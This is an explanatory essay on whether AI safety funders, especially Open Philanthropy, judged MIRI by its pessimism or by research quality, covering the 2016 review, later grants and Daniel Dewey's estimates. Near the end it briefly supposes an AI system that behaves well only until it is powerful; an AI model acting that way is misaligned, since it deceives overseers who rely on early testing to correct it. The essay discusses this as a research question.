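# Separating research-quality judgments from risk-level judgments in AI safety funders' decisions

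## What is the dispute about funders and pessimistic organizations?

AI safety is the field of research and advocacy that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. Little of the work brings in revenue, so a few wealthy donors and their foundations pay for much of it. People in the field disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Some put the chance that AI will kill everyone, or do comparable damage, at a few percent, while others think it is close to certain unless governments stop the companies building it. A person's or organization's risk estimate is the probability they give for such an outcome. A pessimistic organization is one whose leaders publicly give a risk estimate that is high compared with others in the field at the same date.

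When funders reject a pessimistic organization's application for a grant or renewal, critics conclude that the funders penalize alarm. The critics may be right, but a rejection alone doesn't show this. Some of the most alarmed organizations also kept their results secret, pursued agendas that few outsiders shared, or published little, and any of these habits could lose funding even for an applicant who thought AI was perfectly safe.

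Eliezer Yudkowsky made the charge sharply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025). He argued that Open Philanthropy, long the field's dominant funder, had been wrong to expect human-level AI to be about thirty years away and to put the chance of ruin at 10% or less, and that these beliefs "were in control of funding". He asked insiders to prove him wrong, and at least one respondent disputed that the beliefs had much affected research grants.

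### The funders and MIRI

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked mainly on technical research from 2000 until about 2022. MIRI (2025) explained in a fundraising appeal that it has since turned to warning the public and governments about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a book that argues the thesis in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI is clearly a pessimistic organization, and it is also a former grantee of Open Philanthropy, the funder that Yudkowsky accuses. In 2016 MIRI reported a one-year grant of $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, which had at the same time set out its disagreements with MIRI's research approach.

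Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its founding partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune comes largely from Facebook, which Moskovitz co-founded (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna. Coefficient Giving's communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that for most of its history the organization had operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures". Other donors gave over $100 million on its advice in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, but Good Ventures still supplies most of the money. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million, to an organization called Resolution, according to Manifund's *Regranting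 in 2026* (2026).

Two smaller funders recur in the dispute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund pools gifts from many donors, and a few fund managers choose the grants. It belongs to EA Funds, a platform run by effective altruists, who try to direct charity to wherever it will do the most good. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* says Coefficient Giving heavily influenced its methods, so refusals from both EA Funds and Coefficient Giving would be weaker evidence than two independent refusals. Newer funders include the OpenAI Foundation and employees of the leading AI companies, whom Chen (2026) lists alongside Tallinn and Moskovitz in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*.

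One recent gift is evidence against the simple version of the charge. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) records $10 million from Moskovitz in early 2026, a few months after the book came out. That is more than MIRI spends in a typical year, and a donor with a settled aversion to alarm would be unlikely to give it. Still, MIRI gave no reason for the gift, Moskovitz may have changed his mind, and a 2026 donation cannot explain why staff turned anyone down in 2020.

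### How a grant is made

An applicant's risk estimate could affect the decision at any of several steps, and outsiders normally see only the result of the last one. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes these steps. Staff find most grantees themselves and occasionally hold open calls for proposals. The staff member in charge of a case, called the investigator, talks with a possible grantee and, if interested, writes a short note for senior colleagues. If they agree, the investigator starts an investigation, which usually lasts one to three months and takes about twenty hours of the grantee's time. It covers the planned work, the case for its impact, the likely difficulties, and what the grantee would do with larger or smaller sums. The investigator then argues for the grant in a longer document, and senior staff decide, often within two weeks, whether to give conditional approval.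 If they approve, a recommendation goes to the body that holds the money, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, for legal checks and formal approval.

More than 99.5% of the grants that reached conditional approval were paid, so the donor almost never overrules the staff at that stage, though it can still have a large say earlier. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs the board of the company that employs the grant investigators, and Moskovitz sits on it. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in late 2024 that Good Ventures and the other donors each have preferences and restrictions that staff must work around when they recommend grants. Proposals the donor would dislike may therefore never be recommended, and the 99.5% figure would not include them.

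At SFF, by contrast, applicants first seek a small early award, called a Speculation Grant, which guarantees them consideration in the main round. Evaluators called recommenders then state, for each applicant, how much good each additional dollar would do (a marginal utility function). Tallinn states how much to defer to each recommender, and software uses these inputs to calculate proposed sums, which Tallinn can adjust. The method is designed to favor an applicant who excites one recommender over one whom every recommender mildly likes.

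The results for MIRI in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* show how much a recommendation can depend on who evaluates the applicant. MIRI was recommended for $1,607,000, most of it on condition that other donors match it. Of that total, $1,561,000 came from the three recommenders on the Freedom Track panel, $46,000 from the six on the Main Track, and nothing from the three on the Fairness Track. The Main Track figure is not a good measure of disinterested opinion, since Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were two of the six. Even so, MIRI did very well with one panel and got nothing from another in the same round, with the same risk estimate and the same body of work. Without the Freedom Track, it would have received very little, and someone would probably have attributed that to its pessimism.

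### What grant records leave out

Most of the public evidence consists of lists of grants. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that each of its funds publishes the vast majority of the grants it has made. From 2012 to mid-2025, most grants also had their own page with a brief summary of the grantee's work. Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* says that the communications team drafted these pages, including the funder's reasons for the grant, and the investigator approved them. Sometimes the grantee read the text before publication and suggested corrections. These are reasonable precautions against error, but they also mean that a page contains only what the funder was willing to publish about an organization it had just decided to support. The funder never published a few grants because of safety, privacy or political sensitivity, and from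 2023 it omitted the names from most pages on grants to individuals.

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers used to publish reports that gave their reasoning for each grant. These took a lot of time, and EA Funds replaced them with a database that lists the fund, a project summary, the grantee and the amount. In the comments on the announcement of the database, one person mentioned that someone who charted this kind of data had applied for funding and been turned down, and another asked whether that was true. News of refusals tends to spread through informal comments like these. Manifund's *Trace*, a newer database of AI safety grants from many funders, draws on public sources and so has the same gaps.

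The largest gap in the published grant lists is that they omit refusals, so nobody can use them to compute a success rate. Suppose a funder supports three pessimistic organizations and thirty moderate ones. If ten pessimistic and a hundred moderate organizations applied, both groups succeeded 30% of the time and the funder shows no sign of bias. If thirty pessimistic and sixty moderate organizations applied, the rates are 10% and 50%, but the published list is the same. The lists also can't show applications that were never made, perhaps because a funder's staff never got in touch or because an organization expected to fail. They seldom give the amount requested either, and a $500,000 grant is a full success for an applicant who asked for that much but close to a refusal for one who asked for $5 million.

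### Rival explanations for a lost grant

Muehlhauser's post complained in part about people who guess why funders refuse grants. He wrote that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. Staff often turn down work they think is good because another funder suits it better or because they have other priorities that quarter. He was defending his employer, but he was right that a refusal alone doesn't show the reason for it.

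The critics think funders reject some organizations because of how high those organizations estimate the risk from AI to be. For example, if two teams proposed the same experiment and were equally able to carry it out, a funder might reject one because its director tells interviewers that AI will probably kill everyone.

Funders more often talk about research quality, which can mean technical merit, relevance or legibility. Technical merit is how difficult, correct and original the work is, whatever its use; a proof with a gap lacks it. Relevance is how much the work would reduce the risk if it succeeded. A flawless theorem about an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power may have great merit but little relevance if nobody can connect it to the neural networks that companies build. Legibility is how easily an outsider can check what an organization has done and how good it is. A donor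 who requires a complete list of outputs and spending may turn down excellent work because the organization doesn't publish one. A MIRI employee, commenting on the fundraising appeal MIRI (2025), confirmed that MIRI had for years kept research private by default for fear of speeding up the arrival of superintelligence. Another reason the employee gave for not publishing complete lists was that MIRI wants to be free to try strange things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one exhaustively.

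An organization's manner of communication is also separate from its risk estimate, since one with a very high estimate can be courteous and one with a moderate estimate can insult its donors. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post guessed that public criticism of Good Ventures or of Moskovitz makes a grant from Good Ventures less likely. If that guess is right, a blunt organization could lose money because of its bluntness and mistakenly blame its forecast.

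The funder may also be protecting its own reputation or values. On a public forum, Moskovitz objected to the discussion norms of rationalists, the online community of people interested in reasoning that MIRI came from. He wrote that he could not choose other people's norms, "but I can control whether I fuel it". An applicant from that community might lose support regardless of its views on AI. Muehlhauser confirmed a clearer case, in which Good Ventures had told staff that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy on AI policy.

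Finally, MIRI may not have asked for grants, in which case funders didn't refuse any. MIRI ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025, thanks to large gifts in 2020 and 2021. It planned one for 2024 but dropped it because, according to MIRI (2024), it still had just over two years of reserves. Few grants in those years could mean that MIRI had enough money, or that it asked foundations privately and was turned down, since an organization can approach a foundation without running a public fundraiser.

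Several of these explanations can apply to the same grant, and some can cause others. For example, an organization may keep its results secret because it is alarmed.

### Why the answer matters

If researchers can lose funding simply for giving a high risk estimate, those who live on grants have a reason to state a lower number than they believe, or none. Officials and journalists who treat published estimates as expert opinion would then receive understated figures. So would the funder, which would find its own moderate view confirmed by people it pays. If researchers instead lose funding for weak work, they have a reason to do better work and no reason to misstate the risk. Some organizations may face the opposite pressure, because those whose donors give in response to their warnings have a reason not to soften them.

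Some of Open Philanthropy's staff took the danger seriously. One researcher who replied to Yudkowsky had worked at CHAI, an academic AI safety center that Open Philanthropy funded. The researcher recalled asking a staff member for their view, which the staff member declined to give so that grantees would not fit their beliefs to the funder's. The researcher found this frustrating and conceded that grantees might have conformed anyway.

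## What reasons did Open Philanthropy give for its grants to MIRI?

Open Philanthropy made five grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, worth about $14.8 million. The $500,000 grant in 2016 came with by far the longest explanation. Open Philanthropy wrote that it and others had found MIRI's work hard to assess, and that donors would want a frank opinion of it. The write-up mainly gives the opinions of Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation; Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk; and Holden Karnofsky, the executive director. They had strong reservations about MIRI's research but funded MIRI anyway, partly because of its unusual pessimism.

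### How the 2016 review worked

At the time, MIRI worked mostly on Agent Foundations, a mathematical research agenda on how an ideal reasoner would reason and make decisions. For the review, MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five papers or results from the previous eighteen months that it thought particularly noteworthy. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The fifth concerned software that can reason reliably about programs like itself. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, both because it wanted to know whether another hire would be worth funding and because one of its own advisors, Paul Christiano, might have collaborated on the older work.

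Christiano was one of four technical advisors, along with Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each written paper. All four had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which was much closer to existing machine learning than MIRI's work was, so they were judging an alternative to their own approach. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. These outside reviewers did not see logical induction, one of the five results, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Dewey and Christiano reviewed it based on a presentation.

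Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, published the email in which Beckstead explained what the outside academics and the advisors would each judge. The academics would consider how reasonable the arguments were, how new and difficult the results were, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Beckstead specifically excluded whether the work would reduce AI risk. The advisors would consider how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, regardless of whether the agenda was good, and then how much additional results like these would help with AI risk.

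So the academics judged technical merit, and only the advisors judged relevance. MIRI's risk estimate therefore probably didn't lower the academics' marks, although they knew the papers were MIRI's and at least one had looked at other MIRI papers.

Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, especially its relevance to safer AI, and talked with MIRI's staff many times. Beckstead asked MIRI about its management, staffing and budget. After the reviews came in, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to discuss the quality and relevance of the research.

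### The verdicts on progress and relevance

Open Philanthropy reported that both groups of reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". It summarized the advisors' view of the reviewed results as a whole by saying that an intelligent graduate student might produce about as much in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisors thought a supervised student would be substantially more productive. The comparison covers only five results from a selection that favored newer staff, so it is not an estimate of everything MIRI did with its budget of about $2 million a year.

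The notable exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar about HOL, a formal logic in which computers can check proofs. Gödel's incompleteness theorems make it hard for a program to prove that its next version is safe before installing it, because a powerful and consistent logical system cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar built a system that can reason about a slightly weaker version of its own logic, which can reason about a weaker one still, down to any chosen depth. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the paper's outside reviewer guessed that about twenty people in the world could begin such a project immediately. The reviewer also pointed out that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on any real self-updating program.

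The other extreme was a paper on predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One outside reviewer thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive its main results "in a day or two". Another found several problems in the proofs but suspected that the authors could repair them. Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague, Jessica Taylor, posted clarifications.

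The advisors generally did not believe that solving the problems in the agenda would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to find. There was a strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Open Philanthropy concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research it might support. It called this conclusion particularly tentative.

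The advisors judged the HOL paper's merit separately from its relevance to safety. One thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". This advisor expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped, so an obstacle to formal proofs would matter little. The other advisor called the paper a meaningful step forward and about as promising as other AI safety proposals, most of which they also considered speculative.

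The advisors were not all confident in these opinions. One who reviewed the paper "Inductive Coherence" thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood and misjudged the result. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, and Open Philanthropy wondered whether he was more optimistic because he understood the problem better.

### Why the grant was $500,000

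Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more full-time researchers. Open Philanthropy's stated reason for rejecting this option was primarily its reservations about MIRI's Agent Foundations research. The decision meant MIRI received $1 million a year less than it would have under that option, and it is the closest thing to a refusal in these records.

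The staff thought there was a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. They chose the amount they felt would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". They wanted it to show that they saw substantial value in MIRI but did not endorse it enough to meet all its needs. The amount was also close to what they expected to offer strong, but not the very strongest, academic researchers. They did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as those academics' research, but they thought its other contributions made up much of the difference.

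Open Philanthropy chose the size of the grant partly to send a message to other donors, so the amount is a poor measure of how good it thought the research was. A foundation with the same opinion of MIRI but no concern about how the grant would look might have given much more or less.

Open Philanthropy saw a strong chance that it would renew its grant to MIRI after a year, and it planned a deeper reassessment after two years. To renew the grant at that point, it would probably need a stronger and more easily checked case for the relevance of Agent Foundations, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

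### The reasons sorted by type

The write-up contains more than a dozen reasons, which the table sorts by type. A few would fit in more than one row. For example, MIRI's lack of machine learning experience appears under relevance because Open Philanthropy thought safety research works best when it stays close to the latest machine learning.

| Type of reason | For a grant | Against a grant or a larger sum |
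|---|---|---|
| Technical merit | The program was young and might improve; MIRI thought its newest result was its best | Limited progress so far; no clear advantage for MIRI in machine learning research |
| Relevance | Some advisors thought versions of the agenda could have significant value | Little potential compared with other research; little contact with mainstream academia or practical machine learning |
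| Legibility | Few people were qualified to judge the work, so a low opinion of it might be wrong | No convincing case for the work, even after great effort to understand it |
| Risk estimate | An unusually high estimate adds useful diversity to the field | None stated |
| Manner of communication | None stated | Undiplomatic communication and some unprofessional behavior |
| Effect on the field | More safety researchers; help for other people and organizations doing useful work | None stated |
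| Past achievements | Early and detailed writing on the value alignment problem | None stated |
| Fit and practicalities | Shared values; a focus on AI risk and room for more money; compensation for time spent on the review, and more requests for MIRI's time to come | None stated |
| Signal to others | Some support would show that the funder saw value in MIRI | Full support would look like a stronger endorsement |

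The value alignment problem is how to give an AI goals that match what people actually want. Open Philanthropy knew that MIRI had written about it in depth as early as 2001, when very few others paid it much attention. The advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this alone.

Open Philanthropy counted MIRI's pessimism in its favor. The staff thought MIRI was "assigning an unusually high probability to catastrophic accidents" and was pessimistic about how hard it would be to make AI robustly safe. They thought some people in the field should concentrate on how the standard approaches could go wrong, and that MIRI might be especially suited to this. If this reason was sincere, it is direct evidence that in 2016 the funder did not treat a high risk estimate as a fault. But a funder can value dissent without agreeing with it. Diversity is also a reason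 to fund one or two pessimistic organizations, but a weaker reason to fund more.

MIRI's communication style counted against it. According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI had often discussed value alignment in a way that made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. The staff saw a potential for more such harm. They also mentioned unprofessional behavior but gave no examples.

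These complaints are about how MIRI spoke, but tone and content can be hard to separate. Even a calm statement that AI will probably kill everyone might put off a mainstream researcher. If a funder counts that reaction as harm, it is in effect penalizing the organization for its risk estimate. Without examples, outsiders can't tell how much of the complaint was about rudeness rather than the message.

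### What MIRI predicted and how it responded

Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the reviews in advance. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, estimated the chances that outside reviewers would find each paper good, "meh" or bad. The logical induction result is missing from the table because no outsider reviewed it.

| Paper | Forecast: good / meh / bad | What the reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
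| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 10% / 65% / 25% | Impressive work that few people could do |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Defensible mathematics, but of doubtful interest or use |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 8% / 57% / 35% | Too simple and impractical, with gaps in the proofs |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed; the reviews are unpublished |

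If these figures are read as each paper's chance of a "good" verdict, the expected number among the four was between zero and one, and one paper clearly received one. Soares was therefore about right overall, although he gave that paper only a 10% chance. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one reviewer did.

MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. Yudkowsky gave Open Philanthropy another reason to expect this. He thought the ideas that eventually make AI safe would probably have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that." He regarded hard-looking proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused about a subject. By that standard,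 the time a graduate student would need to get the same result is the wrong thing to measure.

If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are only weak evidence that it had achieved little. But a group whose work really was poor could make the same prediction and see it come true. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction and wrote that it saw no compelling alternative, apart from the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

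In its public response, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. Soares agreed with almost all of the review that said a graduate student could do the work in a day or two. He argued that "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" mattered mainly as a pair. Each gave a simple method for one part of reasoning about mathematics, and MIRI had found that the two methods would not combine. Trying to reconcile them had led to logical induction.

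Soares thought he and the advisors disagreed about the research's relevance because they disagreed about two larger questions. He thought it would be much harder than they expected to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could change what kind of AI people build first more easily than they expected. If he was right about the source of the disagreement, how relevant the research looked depended partly on how pessimistic the reader was about making AI safe, and a funder who shared MIRI's pessimism might have rated the same papers higher.

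Gregory Lewis, who debated the review with Soares on an online forum, drew a harsher conclusion from it. He worried more about the quality of MIRI's work than its relevance, because the field needed a diversity of approaches. He thought the graduate student comparison was unfair, given how MIRI and Open Philanthropy had selected the papers, but he could hardly imagine a fairer evaluation overall. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, Dewey had spent 100 hours on the review, and outside experts had read the papers. Lewis argued that if MIRI could not convince someone like Dewey, it was unlikely to convince the wider field. He thought the most likely explanation was that MIRI was working on the wrong problems, doing little good research, or both.

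Soares replied that miscommunication had caused much of the trouble. MIRI had chosen results it considered important, and he had not expected Open Philanthropy to treat them as a test of technical skill. The proof in "Asymptotic Convergence" had taken less than a week. MIRI had also offered a paper on reasoners that model other reasoners as powerful as themselves, which he thought had at least a 40% chance of impressing outsiders, but it did not meet Open Philanthropy's other criteria. He blamed himself for the failure to communicate with Dewey. When Dewey summarized MIRI's views partway through the review, Soares saw that Dewey had misunderstood many of them. Until then, Soares had assumed that Dewey understood his explanations.

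This reply answers part of Lewis's charge about technical merit but concedes that MIRI had serious trouble explaining its work. MIRI could not explain to a patient and knowledgeable reader why its main work mattered. Neither Lewis nor Soares suggested in this exchange that MIRI had lost funding because of its alarm about AI risk.

### Logical induction and the 2017 grant

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, and for improving those probabilities over time. It respects logical relations, so the probabilities of two statements known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. It also learns from patterns, so each possible value of a distant digit of pi gets a probability of about one in ten. The methods in MIRI's earlier papers did only one or the other.

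MIRI published its logical induction result after the 2016 grant, and it changed Open Philanthropy's mind sooner than the staff had expected. In October 2017 the staff recommended $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous yearly rate. Open Philanthropy explained that it had received a very positive review of the result from a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety. Both an Open Philanthropy advisor and the machine learning community considered this researcher outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

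On balance, the staff remained skeptical after considering the advisors' arguments, but they saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", given how different it was from other safety research. They would not normally have made such a large grant because of one good review, but said this one mattered because of MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive perspective, history in the field and shared values. They also worried less about sending the wrong signal, since they had made several more AI grants in the meantime and a large one would stand out less.

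Open Philanthropy based the size of the grant on its usual practice of providing no more than half of an organization's money. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, on condition that MIRI raised the other half elsewhere.

Open Philanthropy more than doubled MIRI's funding after new evidence of technical merit, although MIRI's leaders had not become noticeably less pessimistic between 2016 and 2017. This is what one would expect if the merit of the research mattered to the funder. A strong aversion to MIRI's risk estimate also seems unlikely, because the staff could easily have cited their skeptical advisors and kept the grant the same size. But Open Philanthropy's other AI grants grew in the same period as the favorable review, so nobody can tell how much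 each contributed to the increase.

Lewis had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favorable. He lost, wrote that MIRI was apparently doing better than he had thought, and sent the money to MIRI, the charity Shulman had chosen.

### The committee grants of 2019 and 2020

Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI $150,000 for a program that paid programmers and other technical people while they moved into AI safety work. The remaining two grants were for general support and were much larger.

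| Date | Sum | Period | How Open Philanthropy explained the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Doubts about the research, other benefits, and the signal to others |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | The logical induction review, and half of MIRI's estimated budget |
| February 2019, increased in November | $2,652,500 | Two years | The committee's average |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The committee's average |

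Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) gave hardly any new reasons for the 2019 grant. Staff saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy used nearly the same words for the 2020 grant.

Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how the committee set grant sizes. Its members were staff and trusted outside advisors who knew the organizations. They read materials from the applicants and met to discuss them. Each member then proposed a way to divide a fixed budget among several grantees, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. For example, if four members wanted to give MIRI $1 million, $2 million, $3 million and $10 million, it would receive $4 million, which none of them had proposed.

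Such an average does not show the members' reasons. A member who thought MIRI's forecasts were absurd could lower the total, and one who shared them could raise it, but outsiders saw only the total. MIRI's share also depended on how much the members liked the other organizations that year. Open Philanthropy had set up the committee because it struggled to choose grant sizes and did not understand each grantee as well as it wanted to. It warned other donors that its investigations were sometimes shallower than they assumed. The committee's grants are therefore weak evidence that the funder had come to think better of MIRI's research. They do show that a group of insiders, whatever their motives, was willing to give a lot of money to a pessimistic organization, even though it had decided in late 2018 to keep most new results private.

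MIRI (2020) announced that about $6.24 million of the 2020 grant came from Open Philanthropy's main funders and $1.46 million, or 19%, from a new partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. A later update to the announcement says that Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership and that other funders, whom it does not name, covered Delo's share. MIRI still received the full sum, so Delo apparently contributed nothing.

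The new funding and the rest of the 2019 grant together came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget for 2020 and 2021. This exceeded the limit of half of MIRI's budget that Open Philanthropy had kept to in 2017.

### What happened after 2020

Open Philanthropy's two-year grant to MIRI in 2020 seems to have been its last. A 2025 version of its page on the 2019 grant doesn't link to any later grant, and MIRI didn't mention one in its 2024, 2025 and 2026 funding updates. It is not public whether MIRI applied again and, if so, whether Open Philanthropy turned it down.

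MIRI may not have needed the money for several years. It began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and its yearly spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. When MIRI dropped its 2024 fundraiser, it expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, partly because its investments had done well.

By the end of 2025, this explanation no longer applied. MIRI expected its reserves to fall to $10 million, $6 million less than the two years of spending it likes to hold, and was asking the public for money. It wrote that it did not know how many past funders would support its new work on communications and governance. A year earlier, it had expressed the same doubt about those who had funded its research in 2019. This could mean that MIRI had not yet asked Open Philanthropy, or that it had asked and preferred not to discuss the answer.

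One critic of Open Philanthropy put MIRI on a list of organizations that "could not get OP funding". The critic described the list as an impression from various conversations, and did not say whether MIRI had applied or what reason it had received. Even if the claim is true, it does not show whether any refusal was due to MIRI's risk estimate, its research, its change of strategy or something else.

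Moskovitz's $10 million gift in early 2026 was larger than any of Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI. MIRI thanked him by name and did not mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, so it is unclear whether any grant investigator recommended the gift. An anonymous donor had just given $2.9 million to complete MIRI's fundraiser, so Moskovitz was not covering a shortfall. By then MIRI had given up most of the technical research that Open Philanthropy had doubted in 2016. If that research had been the obstacle, its end could explain the gift, but Moskovitz may also have become more worried about AI.

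## Can a funder judge safety research without judging the risk?

A reviewer can check a proof without having any opinion about AI. A proof with a missing step is incomplete whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 99%, so a funder can judge technical merit almost entirely separately from the risk. Relevance is harder to separate, because to estimate how much a piece of research would reduce the risk, a funder has to guess what kind of systems AI companies will build and how hard it will be to make them safe.

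In the 2016 review of MIRI, for example, the advisors agreed that Agent Foundations was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. To use this opinion, a funder has to estimate how likely that is, and checking MIRI's proofs more carefully would not help with the estimate. The more strongly a funder expects deep learning to produce transformative AI by 2036, rather than later or by a different route, the lower it should rate the agenda.

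Open Philanthropy disclosed its forecast in its advice to applicants for an AI fellowship. It said it decided which research mattered by imagining that developers would create powerful AI with today's most common methods, then asking how those methods might go wrong and what research would help. In April 2022 it recommended about $14.5 million under the heading *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. The forecast was reasonable, but it disadvantaged research that would be useful mainly under other methods, however good that research was.

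### Dewey's estimate of 10%

Daniel Dewey, who had helped lead the 2016 review, published his own reasoning in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), a few months before Open Philanthropy's larger grant to MIRI. He discussed the part of Agent Foundations that had produced all five of the reviewed results. That research aimed for a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, leaving aside how much computing power that would take.

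Dewey often found MIRI's reasons for this work hard to pin down, and he settled on a simple version of the case. In this version, advanced AI will have huge effects, and after some point people may no longer be able to intervene. Developers who lack a satisfying account of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes in designing it. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic, so developers need that account before they design the system.

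Soares thought this was a decent summary but changed the part about minor mistakes. He was worried about early decisions that look small and later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the early-1970s choice of how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He thought most serious flaws would probably lead to a system that didn't work, or one that its developers could see was misaligned but didn't know how to fix, rather than to disaster.

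Dewey agreed with a lot of this. He thought some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if they had no description of how it worked that made them confident it was safe. But he doubted that MIRI's research would produce such a description.

| What Dewey estimated | His figure | What the figure depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The theory will apply to early advanced AI | About 25% | How closely that AI resembles today's |
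| A mature theory would help significantly if there were little other alignment research | About 20% | The same, and the lack of support among AI researchers |
| A mature theory would help significantly, given the other research under way | About 10% | Whether AI can safely learn to reason from people |

To get the first figure, Dewey looked for cases in which a complete mathematical description had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system, and found none. The closest candidate was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. He also suspected that MIRI's theories would use the wrong concepts. Even if someone could describe a neural network as an approximation of an ideal reasoner, that might not help predict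 how the network would fail.

This doubt depends on what advanced AI will look like, not on how dangerous it is. Dewey thought the theory was less likely to apply if advanced AI came soon, and much of his remaining hope rested on the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble today's systems. Someone who thought catastrophe almost certain could share his doubt.

The drop from 20% to 10% depends much more directly on how hard alignment is. Dewey thought it was more promising to train AI to reason in ways that match human examples or that people approve of, an idea he took largely from Paul Christiano. If people approved of every step in a system's reasoning, it could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of approved steps. It could also learn to check with people in unfamiliar situations. It would not need to understand human judgment perfectly. Christiano argued that even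 a vague understanding is enough to know that people don't want to be killed. If the approach had hidden flaws, Dewey expected at least some of them to appear in weaker systems first, while researchers could still respond. He conceded that some failures would not show up early, for example if a system behaved well only until it was powerful.

One commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had criticized it. Christiano replied that his approach was concrete enough to criticize in detail, and that MIRI would eventually run into many of the same problems.

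Someone who expected this approach to fail would have no reason to go from 20% to 10%. Dewey acknowledged the connection when he wrote that significant problems with learning from people would make him "more pessimistic about technical work on AI alignment in general" and also more optimistic that MIRI's theory would help. So one discovery could raise both his estimate of the risk and his opinion of MIRI's research, even if MIRI had proved nothing new.

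Some of his other reasons had little to do with the difficulty of alignment. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants to come from bringing more people with deep knowledge of machine learning into the field, and MIRI's work attracted few of them. In MIRI's favor, other funders were likely to neglect its work, and it could use more money immediately. But he thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

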